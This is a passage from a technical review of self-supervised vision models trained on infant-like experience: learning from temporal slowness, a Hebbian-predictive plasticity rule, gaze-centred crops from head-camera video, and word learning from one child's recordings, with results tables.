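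They used three other settings. The first showed the same toys in plain grey on a blank background, to isolate shape. The second, ToyBox, contains real first-person videos of people moving and rotating objects, with 360 objects from 12 categories. The third, CORe50, has 50 objects from 10 categories, each filmed in 11 places. In every setting, the researchers tested the networks on objects that had not appeared in training.

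They compared three ways of making a positive pair. The baseline used standard image edits (crops, flips, colour jitter and conversion to grey). TT, for "through time", used the next image in the sequence, and TT+ also edited that image. The baseline trained on the same source images as the others, except that it left out changes of distance in the grey-toy setting because they harmed it. The gains from TT+ therefore come from the pairing and not from more varied pictures.

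The table gives linear-probe accuracy in percent at naming the category, for SimCLR, for BYOL (a student–teacher method without negatives) and for VICReg.

| Method and pairs | Virtual house | Grey toys | ToyBox | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, image edits | 32.8 | 52.7 | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| SimCLR, TT | 36.9 | 59.8 | 18.9 | 44.9 |
| SimCLR, TT+ | 53.7 | 62.1 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| BYOL, image edits | 35.2 | 49.6 | 35.4 | 55.2 |
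| BYOL, TT | 36.9 | 57.0 | 21.3 | 44.8 |
| BYOL, TT+ | 51.6 | 53.6 | 39.3 | 61.4 |
| VICReg, image edits | 16.9 | 51.2 | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| VICReg, TT | 26.4 | 38.3 | 15.8 | 24.5 |
| VICReg, TT+ | 43.5 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 50.3 |

TT+ beat the baseline in all twelve comparisons, by 3.7 to 26.6 points, so the gain does not depend on any one method of preventing collapse. The gains were largest in the virtual house, where the researchers controlled what the infant did. Gains on real videos were smaller, and on CORe50 the scores varied so much between splits of the data that the gain with SimCLR was only just significant (P = 0.039).

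Time alone did much worse. On both sets of real videos, TT fell below the baseline with every method, in the worst case from 38.1% to 15.8%. Aubret and colleagues suggest that this is because neighbouring frames hardly differ in colour, which would fit the colour shortcut that Chen and colleagues proposed for crops. When the researchers removed and added ingredients one at a time, colour changes were crucial in the virtual house, and colour jitter helped even with the grey toys. Cropping was easier to replace. With the grey toys, moving the object closer and farther away helped about as much as cropping and resizing.

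The colour result suggests that natural experience may not fully replace hand-picked edits. Aubret and colleagues leave open whether realistic changes in lighting and shadow could replace them, since their infant played under constant light.

Rotating the grey toys faster steadily improved category recognition but made individual toys harder to recognise. Pairing very different views of one toy seems to remove the details peculiar to it and keep the general shape it shares with others in its category. The researchers also trained separate classifiers on single viewing angles and combined their votes. Voting over six angles helped the baseline network a great deal but the TT+ network hardly at all, apparently because the TT+ network could already infer much of the three-dimensional shape from one view. Rotation also worked better than the standard left-right flip, which resembles a half-turn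 for a symmetric object.

The network recognised categories better, both in the training house and in new houses, when the infant turned more often while holding a toy. Its representation also contained less information about the background. Carrying the toy to other rooms helped even more. Pairing frames of one object from different filming places had a similar effect on the CORe50 dataset. When the researchers cut the average stay in one place from 50 frames to 2, while keeping each object for 50 frames on average, accuracy at recognising the category rose from 71% to nearly 100%, and accuracy at recognising the place fell from 73% to 52%. Those category scores are probably for unseen frames of familiar objects, since accuracy on new objects was far lower.

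The best setting in the virtual house had the infant turn at every step and move to another room with its toy, which no real infant does. Aubret and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their simulation shows no hand holding the toy and that their infant moves at random.

### A learning rule for single connections

Contrastive training is hard to imagine in a brain. It needs negatives, which are pairs of inputs that do not belong together. A synapse (the connection between two neurons) would need a signal indicating whether two successive inputs belong together, and would have to reverse its learning when they do not. Networks also normally learn by passing error signals backwards through all their layers, and neuroscientists have not agreed on a biological equivalent.

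Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, proposed a rule that needs neither. It builds on Hebbian learning, the principle that a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides are active together. For a connection that carries activity x into a neuron with output z, the rule is

change in weight = η × x × f′(a) × [ −dz/dt + (λ ÷ σ²) × (z − z̄) ]

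Here η is a small learning rate, f′(a) is how strongly the neuron's output reacts to its input at that moment, z̄ and σ² are the recent average and variance of the output, and λ sets the balance between the two terms in the brackets.

The first term, −dz/dt, is the predictive one. If the output is rising, this term weakens the active connections, which pulls the output back towards its previous value. If the output is steady, the term is zero. Used alone, this term leads to collapse, because a neuron that never fires has a steady output.

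The second term is Hebbian. It strengthens the active connections when the output is above its recent average and weakens them when it is below, so strong responses grow stronger and weak ones weaker. Dividing by the variance prevents collapse. If λ is 1 and the output is 0.2 above average, the term is 0.2 when the variance is 1, but 5 when the output has been nearly constant and the variance is 0.04. A neuron close to collapse therefore amplifies small deviations. The term has little effect on a neuron that already varies a lot, which also keeps its activity from growing out of control.

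Halvagal and Zenke first tested a single neuron on points from two clusters side by side. Successive points usually came from the same cluster, and random noise spread them at right angles to the line between the clusters. With the full rule, the neuron learned to distinguish the clusters over a wide range of noise levels. Without the predictive term, it learned the direction in which the points varied most, which was the direction of the noise once the noise was large enough. Hebbian learning on its own therefore has the same weakness as principal component analysis in the example of the two sine waves.

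They then applied the rule separately to each layer of a deep convolutional network, with an added term that discourages neurons in a layer from responding alike. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, a linear probe reached 63.2% accuracy. Without the predictive term it reached 27.0%, below the 31.6% of a probe trained on the raw pixels. Without the Hebbian term, neurons in every layer stopped responding, and without the added term they all varied together along a single dimension. The full rule, applied layer by layer, was less accurate than training the whole network at once with backward error signals, which reached 72.5%. In these tests, altered copies of a photograph took the place of successive views of an object. The rule also separated objects in computer-generated videos of simple shapes, without any image edits.

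The same rule reproduces the swap experiment. After training the network on natural images, the researchers showed it pictures at three positions on a grey canvas and swapped the object during moves from one of the outer positions to the centre. The output neurons lost their preference only at that outer position. As in the monkeys, responses to the preferred object fell and responses to the other rose. The match is qualitative, whereas Jia and colleagues made numerical predictions, but this rule specifies how connections change, while theirs describes only the resulting changes in responses. Their rule also does not stop responses from becoming ever more alike, which they suggest may be why it overestimated learning after long exposure. They suggest that real neurons may rescale their responses to keep some selectivity, as the Hebbian term does here.

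In another simulation, with 100 excitatory and 25 inhibitory neurons that communicate through spikes, the connections came to favour slowly varying inputs over shuffled versions of the same inputs. Rolls (2021), in *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain*, argues more broadly that slow unsupervised learning of this kind could explain invariant responses to faces and objects, as well as neurons in the hippocampus that respond when an animal looks at a particular place.

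### When slowness misleads

The assumption can fail because other things change slowly too. In *Embodied vision for learning object representations* (Aubret, Teulière and Triesch, 2022), an earlier version of the simulated infant played with each toy for ten steps against one background. The background was as constant as the toy, so the objective favoured neither. Object recognition got worse as the number of backgrounds in the house increased. Turning with the toy in hand solves this by making the background change faster than the toy, so the prior works only if the learner's behaviour makes the right things change most slowly.

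Robots have the opposite problem, because what they need to know about a scene is often what moves. Some robots use a world model, a network trained to predict how its own representation of the scene will change after an action. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) measures how much of the variation in such a representation comes from change over time:

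share = average variance over time within a recording ÷ variance over all recordings and times

Suppose one number in the representation takes the values 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 during one recording and −1.0, −0.9 and −1.1 during another. Its variance is about 0.007 within each recording and about 1.007 overall, so less than 1% of its variance occurs within recordings. The number varies enough overall to pass any test for collapse, but it mostly identifies the recording and carries almost no information about what the robot's arm is doing.

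The paper finds that this share shrinks quickly during training. Most patches of a robot's camera image show things that do not move, such as a table or a wall, and these patches dominate the objective. Even in patches that contain movement, the encoder gradually drops the moving part and keeps the static part, which is easier to predict. The usual remedies for collapse do not help because they only require representations to differ from one another. Halvagal and Zenke's variance term would similarly fail to prevent this if a neuron's output differed between scenes but stayed constant within each.

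Slowness also fails when the viewer turns from one object to another, because the moments before and after the turn form a positive pair of unrelated things. Aubret and colleagues included such pairs on purpose, because a real infant gets no signal that one episode has ended and another has begun. When the infant looks at two successive images of each object, half of its pairs join different objects. With 50 images of each object, only one pair in 50 does. On CORe50, with time-based pairs alone, accuracy on new objects was 22.9% with two images per object and 42.7% with 50.

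Random switches between objects mostly add noise, but Schneider and colleagues found that when one object regularly came before or after another, the network's representations of the two became more similar. The same thing happened to the monkeys' neurons in the swap experiment. Whether this is an error depends on what the network is for. A network that represents a cup and a kettle as similar has confused two shapes, though it may also have learned that they belong together in a kitchen.

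Outside the laboratory, many saccades land on a new object. A video frame from a head-mounted camera usually contains several objects and does not by itself show which one the wearer was looking at. Pairs of whole frames therefore mix the object at the centre of gaze with everything around it, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues apply slowness to central vision.

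## Central vision and gaze: learning from what the eye looks at

A head-mounted camera records a wide scene that is sharp throughout, but its wearer sees only a small part of that scene sharply at any moment. This difference suggests two priors for training. The first, based on foveation (the loss of sharpness away from the centre of gaze), is that a learner should process only a small part of the scene in detail. The second, based on eye movements, is that this part should be where the eye looks. Researchers can test the two separately because a program can crop an image to any size at any location.

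### A glimpse in place of a random crop

SimCLR's random crops already loosely resemble glimpses. Wang, Mayo and colleagues (2021), in *On the use of Cortical Magnification and Saccades as Biological Proxies*, tested whether a closer imitation of the eye would train a network as well. They ran SimCLR with a small residual network on 100,000 unlabelled STL-10 photographs, then measured a linear probe's accuracy on ten categories. A network with random weights scored about 39%. They kept colour jitter, flips and conversion to grey throughout, so the experiments only tested replacements for cropping.

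One of their transformations blurs the photograph more strongly the farther a pixel lies from a chosen fixation point. When this blur replaced cropping, the probe reached only 37–39%, no better than with random weights, although the network almost always picked the right partner for each view out of 511 candidates. Every object was in the same place in both views, so the network could match the views by local detail without learning anything about objects. Random cropping with this blur gave about 78%, slightly below the 81% for cropping with uniform blur.

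Their other transformation imitates cortical magnification. Because the cortex devotes so much of its area to the fovea, the scene as laid out on the cortex looks like a photograph taken through a fisheye lens, with the centre of gaze enlarged and the surroundings squeezed. To build such a view, the program looks up, for each pixel of the new image, which point of the photograph it should show. A pixel at distance r from the centre of the view shows the point at distance e(r) from the fixation point, in the same direction:

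e(r) = r, for r up to R

e(r) = (r + K)² ÷ 2(R + K) + (R − K) ÷ 2, for r beyond R

R is the radius of the undistorted centre, and K controls how quickly the sampled points spread out beyond it. A smaller K gives a stronger fisheye. The main setting was R = 30 and K = 20. If the view is 96 pixels wide and these values are in pixels, the middle of an edge is at r = 48 and shows the point 68²/100 + 5 ≈ 51 pixels from the centre. A corner, at r = 68, shows the point 82 pixels from the centre. The program then rescales the whole grid so that the view covers a random 5% to 35% of the photograph.

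Replacing random cropping with magnification did not measurably lower the probe's score. Over 12 runs each, the probe averaged 79.65% with magnification and 79.72% with random crops, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The result is weaker evidence for the fovea than it seems, because the main setting distorts the image very little. A view that shows up to a third of a photograph around a random point, with a slight fisheye at the edges, is similar to an ordinary random crop. When Wang and colleagues varied R and K, less distortion generally gave better representations. They also fitted the formula to measurements of human V1 and found a K of about −0.5 times R, a much stronger fisheye. A setting with nearly the same ratio (R = 15, K = −7.5) reached 74.4%, compared with 79.5% for R = 15 and K = 50. They attribute this to the test photographs being undistorted. They suggest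 that if the brain learns this way, it may learn mainly from the less distorted region in and around the fovea.

The size of the views mattered as much as the distortion. Accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 76.4% when a view could cover up to 70% of the photograph, and to 72.6% when the grid could extend beyond the photograph's edges. Large views overlap a lot, which makes them too easy to match. Very small views can also do harm, since a patch of white fur, for example, isn't enough to identify a dog.

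To imitate saccades, fixation points were sampled from a saliency map, a prediction of where people would look. This raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points over uniform sampling. Concentrating the fixations too heavily on the most salient spot lowered accuracy, because the two views became nearly identical. The small gain is not surprising, since STL-10 photographs mostly show one object near the middle, and a random glimpse will usually land on it.

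### Where toddlers look during play

Gaze should matter more in a room full of toys, where a glimpse in a random direction may show only carpet. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 38 toddlers aged 12 to 24 months. Each toddler played with a caregiver and the same 24 toys for about 15 minutes, while both wore head cameras and eye trackers.

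The researchers cropped each video frame to a square around the recorded gaze point. The square was 14 degrees wide, somewhat wider than a fist held at arm's length. They then trained a small residual network from random weights on about 560,000 of these crops, using contrastive learning through time, in which each positive pair consists of two moments close together. To test the network, they used a linear probe to identify which of the 24 toys appeared in recordings from eight toddler–caregiver pairs excluded from training.

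Yu and colleagues compared the real gaze with two alternatives. One placed the crop at a random point in each frame. The other kept it at each toddler's average gaze position, as if the toddler moved only the head. They used the average because many of the cameras did not point quite where the eyes did. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for four crop widths, in approximate degrees. The widest crop takes in most of the camera's view.

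| Position of the crop | 7° | 14° | 27° | 54° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler's gaze | 83.1 | 86.3 | 82.8 | 80.5 |
| Fixed at the average gaze position | 82.2 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 78.4 |
| Random | 70.1 | 73.6 | 69.4 | 58.9 |

The 78.4% entry is for the ordinary way to train on head-camera video, with nearly the whole frame and no eye tracking. Narrowing the view to 14 degrees raises accuracy by 5.4 points, and following the toddler's gaze adds another 2.5. So about two thirds of the improvement comes from the size of the crop and is possible without an eye tracker, given a rough idea of where the camera should point. The split is similar for the caregivers' recordings, with 6.6 points from narrowing the view and 2.2 from gaze.

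Random gaze was far worse than a fixed crop, although random crops work well in SimCLR. This is probably because the pictures differ. Two random crops of a typical benchmark photograph usually show parts of the same object, while two random patches of a playroom usually show different things, and pairing them teaches the network to confuse them. Aubret and colleagues had found something similar with a simulated infant. Blurring the periphery improved object recognition only if saccades were short enough to land mostly on the toy. But this doesn't explain the 58.9% for the widest random crop. In most of the recordings, that crop is as tall as the frame and can slide sideways only a little, so it should contain much the same things as the fixed crop.

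Yu and colleagues then varied the time window, the longest interval between the two members of a pair, from a thirtieth of a second to three seconds. Accuracy was highest at 1.5 seconds for the toddlers' recordings but fell with every increase for the caregivers'. A longer window gives more varied views of a toy but makes it more likely that the eyes have moved to something else, and this risk seems to be greater for adults.

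Looking times support this explanation. When separate networks were trained on individual recordings, their accuracy correlated strongly with how long the person looked at one object at a stretch, but only weakly with the total time spent looking at objects. Toddlers looked longer than caregivers at toys they were holding (P = 0.003), and their recordings produced better representations (P = 0.0053). Other differences in looking time between the groups were not significant. A toddler who holds a toy and turns it gives the network many views of the toy in succession, much like the simulated infant in the virtual house.

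A network trained on one toddler's play session did nearly as well as one trained on all the recordings. That is impressive for so little video, but the test was narrow because the probe had to recognise the same 24 toys the network had trained on, in views that people had selected because they showed a toy at the centre of gaze. The adults were caregivers who were often watching the child, so their short looks may reflect supervision more than how adults examine objects.

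### Five months of everyday video

The larger test is the one by Schaumlöffel and colleagues. Their source is Ego4D, about 3,600 hours of video (five months, if played without a break) from 931 people who wore head cameras in 74 places around the world. Eye trackers recorded the wearer's gaze in only 45 of those hours, so the pipeline has to estimate it for the rest:

1. The program takes about five frames a second, each 540 pixels wide and high, which gives 64,380,024 images.
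2. A gaze-prediction network, trained on the 45 hours with real eye tracking, processes eight frames at a time and gives every pixel a score for how likely the wearer was to be looking there. The highest-scoring pixel becomes the gaze point.
3. The program cuts out a square around that point, usually 224 pixels wide. If the square would stick out of the frame, the program shifts it back inside.
4. For each crop, it picks a partner at random from the same recording, up to a few seconds away.
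5. The two crops go through standard alterations such as colour jitter and flips, and then serve as a positive pair for contrastive training.

An earlier version of the study, *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning* (Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues, 2025), specifies that the augmentations include another random crop, taken inside the gaze crop. The biological prior therefore adds to the hand-picked augmentations, whereas it replaces them in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

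Training consisted of one pass through the data. The baseline used the same method on full frames, with two altered copies of one frame as the positive pair. Linear probes tested four abilities: naming ordinary categories, telling apart similar kinds such as car models or flower species (fine-grained recognition), recognising a particular object in new views or places (instance recognition), and recognising types of scene.

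With a ResNet50, average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 67.0% on instance recognition and from 33.8% to 38.4% on fine-grained recognition. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 49.50% to 49.58%. The gains were smaller with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). Instance recognition rose from 65.4% to 68.6% and fine-grained recognition by about one point, but scene recognition fell from 44.5% to 39.8%.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. Nearly half of the ResNet50's gain in fine-grained recognition came from a dataset of textures (47.2% to 57.1%), which is weak evidence that the network learned about objects. The largest gain in instance recognition, from 64.5% to 80.1%, was on COIL100, a set of 100 objects photographed from many angles. The probe was trained on only one labelled picture of each object.

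### Crop size, time and gaze

The method changes three things: how much of the frame the network receives, whether pairs span time, and whether the crop follows the gaze. The experiments roughly separate their effects. The table gives the ResNet50's average accuracy in percent, with 224-pixel crops and a three-second window where these apply.

| Training | Category | Fine-grained | Instance | Scene |
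|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame, pairs from one frame | 45.6 | 33.8 | 59.0 | 43.0 |
| Full frame, pairs across time | 46.3 | 33.8 | 64.7 | 44.3 |
| Gaze crop, pairs from one frame | 46.0 | 34.9 | 57.9 | 40.3 |
| Centre crop, pairs across time | 46.6 | 37.8 | 62.8 | 42.7 |
| Gaze crop, pairs across time | 46.9 | 38.4 | 67.0 | 43.0 |

Combining gaze crops with pairing across time improved fine-grained recognition by 4.6 points. Cropping alone added only about one point, and pairing across time on full frames added nothing. Instance recognition benefited mostly from pairing across time, which added 5.7 points on full frames and 9.1 on gaze crops. Cropping alone slightly lowered instance recognition accuracy.

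Following the gaze contributed the least. Compared with a crop fixed at the centre of the frame, it raised the ResNet50's accuracy by 0.4 points for categories, 0.7 for fine-grained recognition, 0.3 for scenes and 4.2 for instances. Nearly all of the instance gain came from CORe50, where accuracy rose from 17.3% to 28.3%. On the other two instance datasets, the gain was below one point. Accuracy on CORe50 also varied erratically with the length of the window, from 24.1% at two seconds to 28.3% at three and 24.1% at four. With the vision transformer, following the gaze added 0.2 points for categories, almost nothing for fine-grained recognition and 1.0 for instances.

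A centre crop may do so well because people turn their heads towards what they look at. The predicted gaze points cluster near the middle of the frame, so centre crops and gaze-based crops often overlap.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also tried a classical saliency model, which picks out visually conspicuous points without learning from human gaze. Its crops were worse than centre crops for category and fine-grained recognition but better for instance recognition, at 65.9%. By their own figures, the saliency crops close about three quarters of the gap between centre and gaze crops in instance recognition, though they describe this as only a small fraction. Gaze crops still gave the best result in every group with the ResNet50, so predicting human gaze does provide some useful information, though they call the benefit weak.

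### Why a central crop favours objects

In a full frame from a head camera, a cup may take up 2% of the pixels and the kitchen around it the rest. Because the kitchen changes as slowly as the cup, it can dominate the objective, as the static background did in the robot's camera images. Cropping around the cup removes most of the kitchen and often keeps the whole cup.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested this account on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs that comes in versions with the background removed or the main object replaced by background. They compared how much accuracy each network lost on these versions. Networks trained on crops 224 or 336 pixels wide depended more on the object and less on the background than a network trained on full frames. The pattern reversed with 112-pixel crops, presumably because crops that small cut objects into pieces.

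The same mechanism explains the loss in scene recognition, where the background is the useful part. With the ResNet50, scene accuracy rose steadily with crop size, from 38.6% at 112 pixels to 44.3% for the full frame. With the vision transformer, cropping without pairs across time lowered accuracy from 44.5% to 36.5%, and adding those pairs recovered about three points. A central crop is therefore a prior that favours objects, and a poor choice for a network that has to recognise places.

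Part of the gain has a less biological explanation. Photographers usually center the subject and let it fill the picture, and most object benchmarks consist of such photographs. Cropping a head-camera frame around the point of gaze makes it look more like the test images, which the 2025 version of the study gives as part of its motivation. This is a good reason to crop, but it means that the gains partly reflect how closely the training images match the test images, and a test on cluttered rooms might show less benefit.

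Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, found weak evidence that the apparent size of objects matters separately from the background. They applied the same kind of fisheye as Wang and colleagues to pictures of the 24 toys on plain black, which left no background to suppress. Accuracy with a ResNet18 rose from 94.6% to 95.5%, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

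### Keeping pairs within one fixation

If people make three saccades a second, a three-second window contains about nine of them. Many pairs from that window therefore join what the wearer looked at before a saccade with something unrelated that they looked at afterwards. To address this, Schaumlöffel and colleagues tried allowing only pairs from the same fixation. They defined a fixation as a run of frames in which the gaze point moves less than P pixels in 200 milliseconds, with P between 5 and 45. Every kind of object recognition improved compared with allowing all pairs in the window.

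This is probably because two crops from the same fixation almost always show the same thing. They still differ because the wearer's head moves, hands turn the object and the light shifts, and an object representation should ignore these changes. At five frames a second, an ordinary fixation of 200–300 milliseconds covers only one or two frames, so the longer runs are periods in which the wearer kept looking at nearly the same spot, as a toddler does when examining a toy.

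They suggest that the brain could do something similar by suppressing its learning signal during saccades, since people are normally aware of whether their eyes are jumping or resting. This fits poorly with Li and DiCarlo's swap experiment, in which neurons in IT linked what the monkey saw just before a saccade with what it saw just after. But the monkey's saccade went to an object already in view, so in normal life the same object would appear first in the periphery and then in the fovea. A crop around the gaze point contains only the foveal view, so a network trained on such crops cannot use the link the monkeys used and gets the unrelated pairs instead. Another option is to train the network to predict the next glimpse, which does not require the two glimpses to match.

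Pairs that join different objects can still be useful, because people often look in succession at things that belong together. Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured whether their networks gave similar representations to objects that tend to appear in the same photographs, such as a fork and a plate. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the vision transformer scored 0.481 with gaze crops and pairs across time, 0.406 with gaze crops alone and 0.453 with the baseline. Full frames with pairs across time scored highest, at 0.487, since a full frame shows the fork and the plate together. The ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, with much smaller differences.

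### What the crop leaves out

All the main results above, except those of Wang and colleagues, use a hard crop that removes the blurry periphery. A 14-degree crop is also a crude model of the fovea, because it is about seven times as wide as the region of highest acuity and equally sharp throughout.

More realistic versions have had mixed results. *Human peripheral blur is optimal for object recognition* (2018) trained networks with labels on images blurred towards the edges and found that a human-like rate of blurring gave better accuracy than other rates. In the 2025 study by Yu and colleagues, which trained without labels, graded blur lowered accuracy on the toddlers' gaze crops from 86.3% to 85.2% and raised it on CORe50 from 60.8% to 61.3%. Magnification raised accuracy on both, to 86.9% and 63.4%. Yu and colleagues suggest that blur lowered accuracy on the toddlers' crops because the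 toys were large enough for the blur to reach parts of them. Only the CORe50 gain from magnification is clearly worthwhile, and even there, adding magnification to a well-chosen crop improves accuracy by only two or three points.

The gaze data is a second shortcut, because the Ego4D pipeline predicts gaze with a network trained on where people look. The training signal therefore contains human knowledge about what is worth looking at, which a developing child has to acquire. The predictions are imperfect, but this seems to matter little. When the researchers trained on the eye-tracked hours and on comparable sets of video with predicted gaze, real gaze was better by 0.5 to 1.8 points, which is mostly within the variation between sets. *GazeFlow* (2026) predicts whole gaze trajectories and beats earlier methods on Ego4D, both in per-frame accuracy and in matching the timing of human eye movements.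 But if real gaze adds so little, a better predictor is unlikely to change the results much.

An object's exact location can be more useful for training than where a person looked. In *From Clutter to Clarity*, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained networks with labels on crops of ImageNet photographs, taken around jittered fixation points near objects that people had marked. These networks reached higher accuracy than networks trained the standard way, while using about 56% fewer images. Object boxes are much stronger supervision than gaze, since someone has to draw them.

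Adults wore the Ego4D cameras, and Yu and colleagues found that training with a slowness objective benefits less from adult gaze than from toddler gaze. The Ego4D results may therefore underestimate how much a child's eye movements help learning. They may also overestimate it, because a young infant cannot yet pick up a cup, walk to the kitchen or direct its gaze as well as an adult.

None of the three studies includes a network that learns where to look. Researchers have begun to build such networks, but so far they mostly train looking and recognising separately. In *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer* (2026), a transformer that takes in an image through foveal glimpses first learns its representation without labels. A classifier then trains on glimpses at random places, and finally a third component learns to choose the glimpses while everything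 else stays frozen. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) built a foveated system that learns where to fixate and accumulates what it sees in a spatial memory. Its fixation sequences share some statistics with human ones, including a tendency not to return to places it has just visited. This suggests that the demands of a visual task could produce some human gaze habits without any examples of human gaze.

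## Training networks on what infants and newborn chicks see

To study how much a young visual system could learn from its own early experience, which video from adults' head cameras cannot show, researchers train networks on recordings from infants or on simulations of what a newborn animal sees. If a network with only general assumptions learns an ability from this early input, evolution did not need to supply that ability, though it may still have done so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may lack a prior that infants are born with or something else they have, such as more data or control over their own movements.

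### Cameras on infants' heads

The best-known dataset is SAYCam, which Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) used in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*. Three children, known as S, A and Y, wore a head camera for one or two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. The dataset has about 500 hours of video, including 221 from S. At 12 waking hours a day, the video from S covers about 18 days.

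BabyView is newer and larger. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) used a release with 868 hours of video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. According to *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), BabyView's camera records better sound and a taller field of view than earlier ones, so the thing a parent is talking about is more likely to be in the picture.

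A head camera does not record where the child is looking, but the centre of its image is a rough guide. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of infants' and children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the head-camera image.

### What a network learns from one child's video

Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained a separate network on each child. They cut the video into 288-second episodes, about 2,800 for child S, and trained the network to predict which episode a frame came from. Two frames four minutes apart in the same episode have the same target, so the network has to ignore what changed between them and keep what distinguishes their episode from the others. This turns the slowness assumption into a classification task, in which the other episodes serve the same purpose as negatives in contrastive learning.

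The best episode length was about five minutes, compared with one to three seconds for gaze-centred crops. Colour distortion helped less than it did with Aubret and colleagues' pairs of neighbouring frames. Orhan and colleagues suggest that these videos already contain a lot of natural variation.

They tested the networks with a linear probe on about 58,000 labelled frames from child S in 26 categories, such as cat, car seat and computer. The networks did well, sometimes better than one trained on ImageNet, and those trained on data from A and Y also worked on frames from S. But when a network recognised a cat, it usually relied on a region larger than the cat, so it may have used the surroundings too.

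ImageNet was much harder. The network trained on data from child S reached 20.9% accuracy, and those trained on data from A and Y reached 18.1% and 17.6%. A contrastive network trained on S's data without any time signal reached 16.4%, and an untrained network reached 1.2%. Training on data from all three children gave close to 25%.

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, repeated the experiment with larger networks, mostly vision transformers, and newer training methods. They tested the networks on nine tasks, including naming objects, recognising places and outlining objects in an image. The table gives each network's average score as a percentage of the same network's score when trained on all of ImageNet without labels.

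| Training data | Score relative to ImageNet training |
|---|---|
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5 |
| All three SAYCam children | 70.2 |
| Child S | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A | 66.5 |
| 200 hours of Ego4D | 65.6 |
| Child Y | 64.5 |
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |

The standard errors are six to eight points, so most of the differences between the video sources mean little. The 70% figure slightly overstates the result, because random weights already score 18.6%. Training on child S's video closes about 63% of the gap between random weights and ImageNet training.

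The comparison with a tenth of ImageNet shows how repetitive home video is. Child S's recordings (194 hours in this version) contain about 3.5 million frames at five frames a second, and a tenth of ImageNet is about 128,000 photographs. Matching the results of training on the photographs therefore took roughly 27 times as many video frames.

These networks also relied more on the background than the one trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet did too, which suggests that seeing objects against many different backgrounds teaches a network to separate the two.

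"Without strong inductive biases" in the title means without inborn concepts of objects, agents or categories. The networks still had considerable help from image augmentations that people chose. DINO, the student–teacher method that gave the best results, trains on images altered by cropping, colour jitter, blur and solarisation. The masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches and needs only crops and flips, did worst of the three methods. The methods differ in other ways too, so the augmentations may not explain the gap. Orhan and Lake acknowledge that it is unclear whether anything in a child's brain does what the augmentations do.

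### Linking words to what one child saw

Children also hear people talk about what is in front of them. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of child S's recordings to test whether a network could learn words this way. One encoder, already trained on S's video without labels, turned each frame into a vector. Another turned each transcribed utterance into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words. Training with the InfoNCE loss moved each utterance's vector closer to that of a frame recorded when it was spoken, and further from those of other frames.

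In the main test, the network received a word and four frames and had to choose the frame that matched the word. Vong and Lake (2025) report in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* that it was 61.6% accurate over 22 categories, where guessing would give 25%. CLIP, a much larger system trained on captioned pictures from the web, reached only 66.7% on the same test. Some categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous in these frames, so the small gap to CLIP partly reflects a noisy test. The network performed modestly on 64 categories shown in pictures from other sources.

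Vong and Lake repeated the study for all three children, using automatic transcripts. With 41 categories, the best networks reached 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A. They suspect A's recordings were less useful because the parents often discussed things that were out of view. More elaborate language encoders made little difference. Training on about 3.5 times as much material from S also helped little, raising accuracy on the original test only to 63.2%.

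In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) give reason for caution about Lake's claim to Scientific American that "today's models don't need as much input as they're getting." They trained two kinds of vision-language network on 863 hours of BabyView and tested them on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, using both common and rare words from the training vocabulary. Guessing would score 50% on these tests.

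They also measured how well speech matched pictures in each source of training data. They used CLIP to score how similar each utterance was to its own frame and to a random frame, then compared the two sets of scores. The result is 0 if the sets look alike, meaning the real pairings match no better than random ones, and 1 if the sets do not overlap.

| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Accuracy, contrastive network | Accuracy, generative network |
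|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Ego4D | 0.017 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6 | 50.5 |

To check that the match between photographs and captions mattered, they reassigned some of the captions at random. Shuffling half the captions lowered the contrastive network's accuracy only from 66.5% to 64.6%, but shuffling all of them lowered it to chance. Contrastive training can therefore work despite many wrong pairs, but the speech in BabyView matches the picture too rarely even for that. CLIP may miss some real matches in blurry home video, but a newer encoder that also handles video ranked the sources in nearly the same order.

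The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Vong and colleagues tested common nouns on frames from the same child's home, where the same ball and kitchen appear repeatedly. Lin and colleagues mixed many homes and included rare words and grammar. A generic network can apparently learn some frequent words from one child's experience, but not yet language at a toddler's level. Lin and colleagues suggest adding pointing and shared gaze as cues, along with a memory for what people just mentioned.

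### Youngest infants first

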